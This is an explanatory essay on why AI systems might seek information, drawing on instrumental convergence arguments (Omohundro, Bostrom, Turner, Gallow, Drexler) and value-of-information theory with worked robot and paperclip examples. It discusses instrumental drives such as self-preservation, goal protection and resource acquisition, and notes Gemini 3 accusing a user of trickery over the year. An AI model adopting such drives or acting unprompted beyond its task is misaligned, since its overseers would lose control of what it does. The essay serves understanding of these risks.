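# Why a newly trained AI system would seek information about the world

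## What a motive to learn is, and what training already supplies

An artificial intelligence (AI) system seeks information when it chooses an action at least partly to learn something from the result. A program that lists the contents of a folder before editing anything is seeking information, and so is a robot that turns its camera towards a noise. Looking takes time and effort that could go into the task, so a newly trained system may or may not do it. A motive to learn is whatever leads the system to look. Such a motive need not involve feeling, and can be a line of code or a typed request.

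Researchers in several fields have studied information-seeking. Decision theorists work out when an observation is worth the time and effort it takes. Engineers try to get game-playing programs to visit places they have not been. AI safety researchers want to know whether a capable system would start investigating its surroundings without being asked. The answers depend a good deal on what the system already knows and how it learned it.

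### Learning in training and learning by acting

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of many simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the weights begin as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them until the network responds usefully to its input. Language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train mostly by guessing the next word. For each stretch of text, an algorithm compares the model's guess with the word that really follows, then shifts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely.

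The model does not choose its training text. It learns French grammar or the melting point of lead whether or not it ever has a use for them, so it can acquire an enormous amount of knowledge without any motive to learn.

Reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by higher reward more likely, comes closer to needing a motive. The system acts during training, and its actions determine what data it learns from. A game-playing program that never opens a door gets no data about the room behind it. But the push to try things can come from outside the system. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the training code makes the system act at random a small fraction of the time, epsilon, and otherwise take the action that looks best. Some of the random actions open doors, though the system did not choose them for that purpose.

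Developers then usually stop changing the weights. *SoftModel* (2026), a proposal for networks that grow new parts while in use, starts from the premise that nearly all neural models have weights that change in training and stay constant in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may collect feedback and train a new version later. Until it does, a coding assistant trained in January has no knowledge in its weights of a software library released in March, and it can repeat a mistake that a user has repeatedly corrected. One reason for the freeze is that new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Another is that users could otherwise teach a public chatbot almost anything.

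Once a language model's weights are frozen, new knowledge reaches it as text in its context window, the stretch of text it can draw on at one time. Some of this text arrives unasked, as when a user pastes in a document. The model has to get the rest itself, by running a web search, opening a file or asking the user a question. None of this changes the weights, so the model loses the information once the text is gone, unless another program has stored it. Transformer compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and relies on notes and tattoos.

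Some language models' weights can still change after training. Jiajun Fan and colleagues have built a language model that edits its own weights, and Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite their paper as a turning point. Google's Titans design keeps the main network frozen but attaches a small memory module whose weights change whenever the input is surprising. Neither kind of change explains why a system would seek information, since even a module that learns from surprising input has to encounter that input first. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experience, and that nobody had yet demonstrated this. Such a system would need a motive to learn even more than a frozen one does, because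 its own choices would determine what it became.

### What a new language model has and lacks

A newly trained language model already has a great deal of general knowledge, but it lacks the particulars of the situation it is used in. For example, it can explain how hospitals draw up their rotas, what usually goes wrong with them and which programming language would suit a tool for fixing them. But it does not know that the person typing is a nurse, that she needs the rota by Friday, or that the spreadsheet she mentions has two tabs.

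Its general knowledge also stops at a certain date. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defines a model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the date up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* give a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026, so the model's knowledge was about two months out of date at release. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same June cutoff for Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

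The current date is missing too, so someone has to supply it. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and apps do this through a system prompt, a text that the operator places before the user's first message. In the version for Claude Opus 5, which appears in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the date is a blank that software fills in at the start of each conversation. The prompt also states that the US government restricted access to two Claude models in June 2026 and lifted the restriction at the end of that month. These events happened after the training data ends, so Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Developers who use the model through Anthropic's programming interface do not get this system prompt and have to add the date themselves.

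Training leaves a model with some idea of the year, which makes matters worse in one respect. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* First, they gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and checked whether the likeliest next word was in the past tense (*was*, *were*) or in the present or future (*is*, *are*, *will*). The first year for which the past tense is no longer likelier is the year the model implicitly treats as the present. Across 13 models that had been through only the text-prediction stage, that year differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. Second, they asked models for the year directly. Two versions of OLMo 2 gave scattered answers, mostly years out of date and with only about 5% confidence, until developers trained them on examples of instructions and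 good replies. After that, both answered 2023, the year their data ended, with confidence above 50%.

The researchers then tried to correct the models by stating a different year in the prompt. When asked what year it was, the models switched to the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses changed to match in only 1.7%. These models were small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may differ. But the result suggests that telling a model a fact about its situation can change its answers to direct questions while leaving older assumptions in place elsewhere.

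A system can also lack a piece of knowledge without detecting the gap. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, its training data ran only through 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model would not accept that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trickery. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* attributes this to Karpathy having forgotten to switch on the search tool. With the tool on, the model checked the headlines he had shown it and conceded that the year was 2025. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates two requirements for information seeking. The system needs a means of looking, and it needs to treat the matter as open, because a model that is sure of the date has no reason to check it, even when much depends on getting it right.

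### Goals, policies and rewards

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, as some people play the piano because they love playing. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For example, a pianist might practise scales to pass an audition, and will probably stop if the audition is cancelled.

A policy is the rule a system uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. A driver who brakes for an amber light when the stop line is far away, and drives on when it is close, has a policy for amber lights, even if she has never put it into words. In a modern AI system, the policy is usually the trained network.

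Reward is the number that reinforcement learning uses to grade what a system does. It shapes the system's policy, but the system does not necessarily come to pursue it. Similarly, giving a dog a biscuit for sitting when told makes it more likely to sit next time, but the dog may then sit to get a biscuit or simply because it hears the word.

Exploration means trying actions to learn, and exploitation means taking the action that now looks best. A commuter who tries a side street one morning is exploring. She may lose ten minutes, but if the street is faster, she saves time on every later trip. If she is changing jobs next week, the experiment is hardly worth it. The value of exploration depends on how much time is left to use the result.

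### Three senses of curiosity

In everyday language, the word "curiosity" covers several of these things. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, distinguishes three senses in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. Curiosity can mean a set of behaviours that help in figuring out the world, a drive that evolution built into humans because it produced those behaviours, or something that people value for itself, as part of what makes life fun.

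Soares was answering a claim he often heard from economists and technologists, that an AI will surely be curious as humans are because it could not learn without curiosity. He begins with the parallel case of survival. An AI sent to fetch coffee has to avoid being destroyed on the way because, in a phrase he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The AI can do this without fearing death, as long as it works out that being hit by a truck would end the errand and rejects plans that involve stepping in front of trucks.

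The same argument applies to knowledge. A system with a difficult target needs to know a lot about the world. It will probably have to notice when something surprises it and investigate until it has a usable explanation. But it could do this by calculation, reasoning that an unexplained instrument reading might upset its plan and is therefore worth an hour's work. That reasoning doesn't require a drive to learn or make understanding valuable apart from the plan. Soares concludes that a system's need for these behaviours doesn't imply that it would value curiosity for itself, and he suspects that it wouldn't.

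Once further knowledge was no longer useful, a system that investigates for the sake of a plan would stop, while one that valued understanding for itself would continue and might let the plan suffer.

One reader who replied to the post expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives anyway, unless developers work to prevent it. The reader grants that a superintelligent system could decide to investigate things as part of a plan, but argues that it must first become superintelligent, and that a drive to explore would be very effective in helping it learn along the way. This is a fair point about how training might go, but it doesn't affect Soares's reasoning, since he had allowed that an AI might develop something vaguely like a human drive. Humans are evidence that such a drive can develop, since evolution favoured curiosity for its usefulness and many people now value it for its own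 sake. But one example doesn't show that this is inevitable, especially in systems whose training differs so much from evolution.

### Where a motive could come from

Intelligence alone does not make a system want to understand its surroundings. A strong chess engine beats every human player, yet it never tries to find out who its opponent is or whether the game is part of a tournament. Given a position, it examines many millions of possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and returns the move with the best prospects. Its scoring depends only on the board and the rules, so no further observation could improve its score, and it could not make one anyway because its only action is a move. Its search does turn up things that were not obvious before, but it calculates them from the position and the rules it already has.

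The chess example has limits, because chess is a closed world and most work is not. Soares expects useful, generally capable AI systems to do something like pursuing goals, since it is hard to achieve goals without in some broad sense trying to. If he is right, few such systems will be as indifferent to the world as a chess engine. Their interest in the world will still come from their goals and what they can do about them, and intelligence will make them better at learning once they have a reason to.

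A system might seek information because it has a goal that depends on facts it does not have. Finding out those facts then becomes an instrumental goal, and some philosophers argue that this holds for almost any final goal. A system might also seek information because its designers rewarded it during training for reaching new situations or for being surprised, in addition to rewarding it for the task.

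A third is a learned habit. If looking around tended to raise the reward during training, the system may keep doing it afterwards, whether or not it represents any purpose in doing so. According to another reply to *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, this habit forms only if several conditions are all met. The training environment must be unpredictable enough that no fixed routine will work, but not so unpredictable that discoveries are useless. The system also needs a way to turn what it finds into reward, enough time to do so, and a memory to store what it finds.

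The last candidate is an instruction. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to check whether a file the user mentions is present, because the user may have forgotten to upload it. Anthropic also tells it to look for newer information about the June restrictions when it can search. The same prompt describes Claude as "intellectually curious", which in Soares's terms calls for the behaviour but leaves open whether anything like a drive lies behind it. Such instructions work only because earlier training gave the model a different habit, that of following written instructions. Instructions can also be indirect. A user who asks the system to fix a failing program may not mention reading the program first, so the system has to work out for itself that it should.

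## A paperclip maker on its first day

Philosophers writing about AI goals often imagine a system whose only final goal is to make paperclips. That goal doesn't include curiosity, so if the system would still investigate its surroundings, the reason must lie in how goals work in general.

Suppose the system starts up in a factory it has never observed. It knows from its training how machines cut and bend wire. The factory has two production lines, A and B, and an engineer has removed a part from line A. If the system starts line A, the wire will tangle and the factory will make nothing that day. Line B would make 40,000 paperclips. A camera above the lines would show which one is missing a part, and checking it would take about a minute.

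### The argument in five premises

Most people would expect the system to check the camera. The argument for that expectation has five premises:

1. The system pursues an outcome. It picks actions by what it expects them to lead to, and it prefers results with more paperclips.
2. It is uncertain about its situation. For all it knows, either line could be the broken one.
3. The best action depends on what it does not know. It should start line B if line A is broken, and line A if line B is.
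4. It can find out, because the camera works and the system can use it.
5. Finding out costs less than it gains. A minute of lost production is about 28 paperclips, while a wrong guess costs 40,000.

If all five premises hold, the plan that produces the most paperclips includes checking the camera, and a system that plans well will check it. Decision theorists have an exact method for making the comparison in the fifth premise, but here one side is so much larger than the other that the method isn't needed.

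The conclusion depends on each premise. If the system could start both lines at once without harm, the state of line A would no longer affect what it should do. If the camera were dead and the system had no other way to check, it would have to guess. The system itself also has to be uncertain. A paperclip maker that was as sure about line A as Gemini 3 was about the year would start it and jam the machine.

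### Changing the goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals. One way to test whether this applies to seeking information is to give the system a different final goal in the same factory.

Giving the system a different goal would not change its uncertainty or its means of looking, because both depend on its situation. A system that starts up in the same building to calculate digits of pi knows just as little about the place and has the same camera. It has no use for facts about bending wire, but it does need to know where its electricity comes from and whether someone turns off the power at six.

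For some other goals, hardly any facts matter. A system whose only goal is to press a red button in front of it will do so whatever state the production lines are in. A system in a hurry also has less reason to gather information. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a system that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its own mind or stockpile resources first, since that would delay the delivery. It might check that the shop is open, but it would not investigate the rest of the town.

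Learning itself works against a few goals. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives as examples an AI that aims to be as unintelligent as possible and one that aims to use as few resources as possible. The first would have reason to leave the camera off. The second would have to weigh the electricity the camera uses against the resources the picture might save.

So the argument covers a wide class of goals, those that depend on how things turn out in a world the system can affect but cannot yet predict. Two systems with such goals may still investigate quite different things. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* allows for this by dividing possible policies into two groups, for example those that try to move matter and energy efficiently and those that don't. Convergence then means that the best policies for many different goals fall into the same group, even if their details differ. For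 information, that group would contain every policy that checks something before committing substantial resources.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro did much to develop the idea that AI systems would share instrumental goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The drives he lists in the abstract are for systems to model and improve themselves, to clarify their goals and protect those goals from change, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

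A drive to gather information is not on that list, nor is it in the talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). In the talk, he names the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. The closest thing to curiosity there is a system's drive to model itself, which leads it to seek information about itself rather than about the factory. A system that rewrites its own code may be stuck with a mistake for the rest of its existence, so it has good reason to study itself in detail before changing anything.

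Five years later, Omohundro does discuss information. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he describes an "exploration drive" to search for further resources, and adds that systems will want to acquire information by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors. He makes both points under the heading of resource acquisition and gives no separate argument for the one about information.

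Information doesn't fit neatly into the category of resources. A second tonne of steel is about as useful to a paperclip maker as the first, but learning a second time that line A is broken is useless. Most facts about the factory, such as the colour of the canteen walls, wouldn't help even once. A general desire for resources therefore doesn't imply a general desire for facts.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses five instrumental goals that he expects many intelligent agents to share: self-preservation, keeping their final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. Under cognitive enhancement, he argues that better reasoning leads to better decisions, which make an agent more likely to achieve its goals, and that agents will tend to value "many kinds of information" for similar reasons. He also expects more intelligent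 agents to be better at recognising what would serve their goals.

Bostrom then writes mostly about the limits of knowledge's usefulness. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. In the factory, the system wouldn't have to study the machines if a foreman always answered its questions correctly, although it would still have to ask. Knowledge also takes time to acquire and space to store, so an agent may prefer to have less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

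Some agents may have final goals that involve not knowing certain things. Others may benefit from ignorance when dealing with other agents. For example, a negotiator can't reveal her employer's highest price if nobody has told her what it is. Bostrom also doesn't expect agents to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs can lead an agent to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, but an agent that is never offered such bets loses little by keeping those beliefs.

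He sees a much stronger motive in the special case of an agent whose goals have no upper limit and which is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly because it might then be able to shape the whole future.

Modest goals can also keep an agent investigating for a long time. In a footnote, Bostrom considers an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each test would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no other action had higher expected value. Bostrom uses the example to show that a small goal can lead to unlimited resource acquisition. The tests are also a form of information seeking, and they continue because the agent never becomes completely certain. They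 would stop as soon as testing had a downside that mattered to the agent, such as wear on the paperclips.

### Why theorems about power do not settle the matter

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the convergence thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They worked with Markov decision processes, in which a system chooses among the actions available in its current state, and each action has a set probability of leading to each next state. A reward function assigns every state a number, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. They proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions tend to lead to states that keep more options open.

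For example, a corridor ends in two doors. The left door leads to a single room, and the right door leads to a hall with three rooms. If the reward in each room is an independent random number, the best of the four rooms will be on the right three times out of four. The right door is therefore the better choice under most reward functions, even though the best room differs between them.

The theorems do not show that a system would look around, because they describe what is best in a known environment, and the paperclip maker does not know which environment it is in. An optimal policy is by definition the best one for the actual layout and rewards, so a system following it goes straight to the best room without opening any other door. In the factory, the optimal policy is to start line B at once. Turning on the camera would waste 28 paperclips, because the policy already takes account of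 the missing part.

The theorems would not establish a drive for information even if we counted the system's beliefs as part of its state. Checking the camera would then move the system from doubt to knowledge, and the optimal policy for this larger problem could well include the check. But the theorems rely on counting reward functions, and in the larger problem these would include rewards for staying in doubt about line A, whereas the paperclip maker's reward depends only on paperclips. To establish a drive for information, someone would have to prove a further result about rewards that depend on the world and not on the system's beliefs about it.

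### Whether trained systems pursue anything

The thought experiment assumes that the system pursues an outcome. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long written about advanced AI, doubts that training produces such systems by default. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he traces that assumption to biology. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so every mental ability in an animal developed to serve those ends. Training selects a network's weights for how well they perform tasks, not for the network's own survival.

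According to Drexler, this produces "responsive agency", in which systems apply their intelligence when someone prompts them or gives them a role. He points out that Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that act on final goals, and that being able to reason about goals is not enough to make a system such an agent. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, cites Drexler in support of a similar view and writes that language models will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything. Left unprompted, a system like that would do nothing on its first day in the factory and would have no use for the camera.

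Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version lists things he is not claiming. He accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and he calls instrumental convergence arguments "correct given their conditions". He therefore objects only to the first premise, not to the step from having a goal to seeking information.

The opposing view is that training tends to produce drives because drives are useful. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, uses hot meals as an example. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it gave people a separate desire for hot meals, which usually served that end. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the same site, describes how training might do likewise by strengthening whatever mechanism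 most easily improves performance, even if this builds in drives that the developers never intended. Both pages conflict with Drexler's account of what training produces by default, though neither is a reply to him. If they are right, a system could come out of training with a tendency to investigate that persists even when investigating is no longer useful.

Drexler accepts some of this, and in a footnote he lists several routes to goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour, including reinforcement learning in an environment and imitation of the humans in the training data. He regards these as risks of particular designs, which developers can reduce, and not as consequences of intelligence. So the two sides differ over how often such drives will appear and how hard they will be to remove. Comparisons with evolution can't settle this, because each side cites one that supports its view. Drexler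 prefers the comparison with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasant to have around.

The argument about the factory requires the system to pursue an outcome only while it is working, which Drexler does not deny. If a manager tells a responsive system to make as many paperclips as it can before midnight, the system has a goal until midnight, and the other four premises apply as before. Drexler's own proposal for organising AI work has separate systems for planning, for carrying out plans and for observing the results, so gathering information is an assigned job. If he is right, the only investigation that disappears is the kind nobody asked for, which is also the kind that would worry the factory's owners most. An example is a system searching the building after midnight for anything that might help it make paperclips next year.

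### A goal picked at random

Gallow grants that the system has goals and asks how much follows if nobody knows what they are. He first distinguishes the claim that certain things would be useful for an agent to have from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines the two. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad makes the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

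For the paperclip maker, this casts doubt on the premise that information is worth more than the agent gives up to get it. It is easy to show that a complete inventory of the factory would be useful, but much harder to show that making one is worth losing a day's production. Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence could learn such things with little effort. He answers that a cost is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the costs low is already assuming something about its goals. This objection doesn't apply to the camera check, because the goal there is known and both the loss and the gain can be counted in paperclips.

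Gallow then supposes that an agent's goals are random. Each complete way the world could go gets a number for how much the agent likes it, independent of all the other numbers. Given any two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its goals unchanged or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. If anything, enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer.

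Of the items on Bostrom's list, keeping its goals unchanged thus has the strongest case, but even that is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument makes little difference to the camera check, which takes a minute and is useful the same day.

Gallow does not test information, but his method extends to it. Suppose that each line has an even chance of being the broken one, and that the system can either look first or start a line without looking. There are eight possible worlds, depending on which line is broken, which line the system starts and whether it looked first. Each world gets an independent random value from the same bell curve. If the system looks, it can choose the line it prefers in each situation. If it doesn't, it can only choose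 the line it prefers on average. Looking is the better choice in about 58% of these random assignments, a tendency too weak to call a drive.

The figure is so low because a random goal can include preferences about looking itself, as well as about the result. The system may happen to dislike worlds in which it turned on the camera. If its goal depends only on which line is broken and which line it starts, a free look can never leave it worse off. Looking then makes it strictly better off in half of all cases. In the other half, it prefers the same line whichever one is broken, so the camera could not change its decision.

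Gallow's result therefore depends heavily on whether the values of different worlds are independent. For a paperclip maker they are not, because two worlds with the same number of paperclips are equally good whether or not the camera was on. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that the way he spreads probability over goals is the right thing to object to, and asked critics which distribution he should use instead. He also concedes in the paper that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, though he sets the point aside. His result counts against inferring a drive for information from intelligence alone, but much less against predicting one in a system whose goal is to make a product.

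He also describes a case where an agent that wants only paperclips would give some up to avoid learning something. Someone has analysed the agent's program and predicted, without error, whether it will later hand over one paperclip when asked. If the prediction was yes, the agent has already received 100 paperclips. Before the request comes, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

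Gallow considers an agent that chooses whichever action it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it stays ignorant of the prediction, it will hand over the one paperclip, because doing so is evidence that it has the 100. If it hears the prediction, handing over the paperclip is no longer evidence of that, so it will keep the paperclip. The prediction must then have been no, and the agent ends up with nothing. An agent that foresees this, and can't bind itself in advance to hand over the paperclip, will give up the 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction and finish with 9 instead of none. An agent that could stick to a plan would refuse to give up the 90, hand over the one and finish with 99.

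In the usual formal models, information that takes no time or resources to obtain can never make an agent worse off. Bostrom had noted that those models assume other agents can't inspect the agent making the decision, and Gallow's case drops that assumption. His case could matter for AI systems, since developers can inspect a program or run copies of it to predict what it will do. It does not affect the choice between the two production lines, because line A is missing its part regardless of what anyone has predicted about the system.

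## A robot deciding whether to look before it chooses

The paperclip maker's choice was easy because it would lose far less by checking the camera than by guessing wrong. Most choices about whether to look are less clear. Looking may take longer, the result may be unreliable, or the system may already have a fair idea of what it will find. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a way to calculate the value of looking.

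The value of information is how much better a system expects to do if it can observe something before it chooses. The engineer Ronald Howard defined it in 1966. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) defines it as the highest expected utility the system can reach with the observation, minus the highest it can reach without it. Utility is a number for how much the system values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

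### A part in one of two boxes

A repair robot needs a part that is worth 10 units of utility to it. The part is in box A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in box B, and the robot has time to open only one box. If it chooses without looking first, opening A gives it 6 units on average and opening B gives it 4, so it should open A.

A perfect scanner would always lead the robot to the part, so the robot would expect 10. This makes the perfect scan worth 4, and no other way of locating the part can be worth more.

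Suppose the robot has only a cheap scanner, which points to the right box 80% of the time wherever the part is. There are four possible cases, with these probabilities:

| | Scanner points to A | Scanner points to B |
|---|---|---|
| Part is in A | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Part is in B | 0.08 | 0.32 |

If the scanner points to A, the robot opens A, as it would have done anyway. If the scanner points to B, the part is in B with probability 0.32/0.44, or about 73%, so the robot opens B instead. By following the scanner, it finds the part 80% of the time, which gives an expected value of 8, or 2 more than without this scan.

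All of that gain comes from the right-hand column, because a reading of A doesn't change which box the robot opens. In 32% of cases the scan keeps the robot from opening an empty box, and in 12% it leads the robot away from the correct box. The difference is 20 percentage points, and 20% of 10 is 2.

Scanning usually takes time or power, which Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, subtracts from the value of the information. If running the scanner uses 3 units, the robot should skip it and open A. But if a supplier has packed 50 vans identically and the robot's one choice of box will apply to all of them, the scan is worth 100 units and still uses only 3, so the robot should scan.

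Now suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that the part is in A. A reading of B would lower its confidence to 69%, and a reading of A would raise it to 97%. It would open A in either case, so the scan is worth nothing, even with 50 vans. A scanner of this kind helps only if it is more reliable than the robot's own best guess. The scan is then worth 10 times the difference between the two.

So a system has more reason to look when the stakes are higher and when it can use the answer more times, and no reason to look when no answer would change what it does. The 90%-sure robot would still learn something from the scan, but only a system that valued knowledge for its own sake would have a reason to run it.

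### Why free information cannot lower the average

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that an agent which maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by accepting free information before it decides. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had anticipated the result in a 1931 paper, as Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey also had the idea before Good, in notes that he never published.

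To prove this, let f\* be the option that looks best given the robot's present beliefs. For each possible reading e, let p(e) be its probability and U(f | e) the expected utility of option f once the robot has that reading.

1. Whatever the reading, the best option given that reading is at least as good as f\*, because f\* is still available. So max U(f | e) ≥ U(f\* | e).
2. Multiply both sides by p(e) and add up over all the readings: Σ p(e) max U(f | e) ≥ Σ p(e) U(f\* | e).
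3. The right-hand side is just the expected utility of f\* now, since averaging over every possible reading brings the robot back to its present beliefs.

The left-hand side is the robot's expected value if it looks before choosing, and the right-hand side is its expected value if it chooses at once. The left-hand side is strictly larger if there is some chance of a reading that makes another option better than f\*. In the box example, f\* is opening A. The left-hand side is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8, and the right-hand side is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 2.73 = 6.

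The guarantee holds only on average. Pettigrew gives a case in which true information does harm. You think that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so you would stay in. Then you learn that it is either sunny or windy. Going out now averages 10, so you go, but it is windy and you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had by staying in. The theorem allows for such losses, but implies that the gains in other cases outweigh them.

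The proof also uses the robot's own probabilities. If its beliefs are badly wrong, the robot can satisfy the theorem and still do poorly, and one that starts out convinced that looking is dangerous may never look.

A system in its first hour of work may not know yet which decisions it will have to make. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds in this case, provided that when the system learns what its task is, it also takes account of anything it can infer about the world from the task. If there is one chance in ten that somebody will ask the robot for the part, a free scan now is worth 0.2 (as long as the request itself gives no clue to where the part is). That's small, but a floor plan of the building might help with dozens of possible requests, and its value is the sum of what it would add to each, weighted by how likely each one is.

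Hosiasson also proved, more generally, that the agent never expects to do worse by using the more informative of two sources, if that source includes everything in the other and both take the same resources to use.

### Testing for value with a diagram

Often nobody knows the probabilities, but a designer may still know what affects what, and that can be enough to show that an observation is useless. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) give a test for this that uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing with one item for each chance event, one for the decision and one for the payoff. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and an arrow into the decision means that the system observes the item at the other end before it decides.

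For the robot, an arrow runs from the part's location to the scanner reading, because the location affects the reading. Another runs from the reading to the choice of box. Both the choice and the location have arrows to the payoff.

To find out whether observing an item could ever be worth something, the designer does the following:

1. Draw an arrow from the item to the decision, if there isn't one already. The item can't be something that the decision itself affects.
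2. Pick out the payoffs that the decision can affect. If there are none, no observation has any value.
3. Treat the decision as known, along with everything else the system observes, and check whether an open path still connects the item to one of those payoffs.

A path can follow arrows in either direction. Observing an item on the path closes the path if the item lies between its cause and its effect, or if it is a common cause of its two neighbours. If two arrows on the path point into the same item, the path is closed unless the system observes that item or something it affects.

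The scanner passes the test because an open path runs from its reading back to the location and on to the payoff. The path is open because the robot can't see the location. If the boxes were glass, the robot would see the location directly, the path would close, and even a perfectly accurate scan would be useless. The colour of the walls also fails the test, because no path connects it to the payoff.

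The head-to-head rule is less obvious. Suppose the scanner is less reliable when its battery is low, so that the battery level and the part's location both affect the reading. On its own, the battery level is useless because it is unrelated to where the part is. But once the robot has a reading, the battery level can help it judge how far to trust that reading. Say the battery is full 60% of the time, and the scanner is always right when the battery is full and right half the time when it is low. The scanner is then right 80% of the time overall. A robot that can check the battery follows the reading when the battery is full and opens A when it is low, so it expects 8.4 instead of the 8 it would expect without checking.

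With other numbers, checking the battery can be worthless even though the diagram is the same. If the scanner were right 90% of the time on a full battery and 70% on a low one, the robot would follow it in both cases and gain nothing from checking. Similarly, the robot that is 60% sure of A and the one that is 90% sure have identical diagrams, but the scan is worth 2 to the first and nothing to the second. An observation that fails the test is worthless whatever the numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that any observation that passes would be valuable with some set of numbers, so no test based on the arrows alone can correctly rule out more observations. They acknowledge that the method doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and that the designer must already know the causes.

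They wanted to predict what information a trained system would come to use. In one of their examples, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. They assume that an applicant's school affects the grade and that gender does not, so the model has a reason to use the school but not gender. A designer can apply the same reasoning to a system that might seek information. If the designer can arrange the task so that no open path connects a fact to the payoff, a system that optimizes only for the payoff has no use for that fact.

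The test in *Agent Incentives* covers a single decision, but a robot that looks and then chooses makes at least two. Van Merwijk and colleagues extended the test to several decisions, for systems that remember whatever matters from earlier ones. Their method deletes useless arrows into decisions one at a time until none are left, because deleting one can show that another is useless. Suppose one robot scans some boxes and leaves a note for a second robot, which chooses a box. If the second robot's boxes are made of glass, it can see inside them and doesn't need the note. Once the arrow from the note is deleted, the first robot's scan no longer leads to any payoff, so the scan is useless too.

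Forgetful systems are harder to analyse. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees a coin land, takes an action, forgets the result and then has to state how the coin landed. If the agent can see its earlier action, it can use that action as a reminder, for instance by raising its left arm for heads. It will then always be right, instead of half the time. So a forgetful agent can have reason to look at traces of its past actions. An existing test for useless observations covers many forgetful systems, but Carey and colleagues leave open whether it catches every such observation.

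### Agents for which free information can be bad

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions, which are fairly strong. The agent must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will respond to the information correctly, and looking must change nothing except the agent's beliefs.

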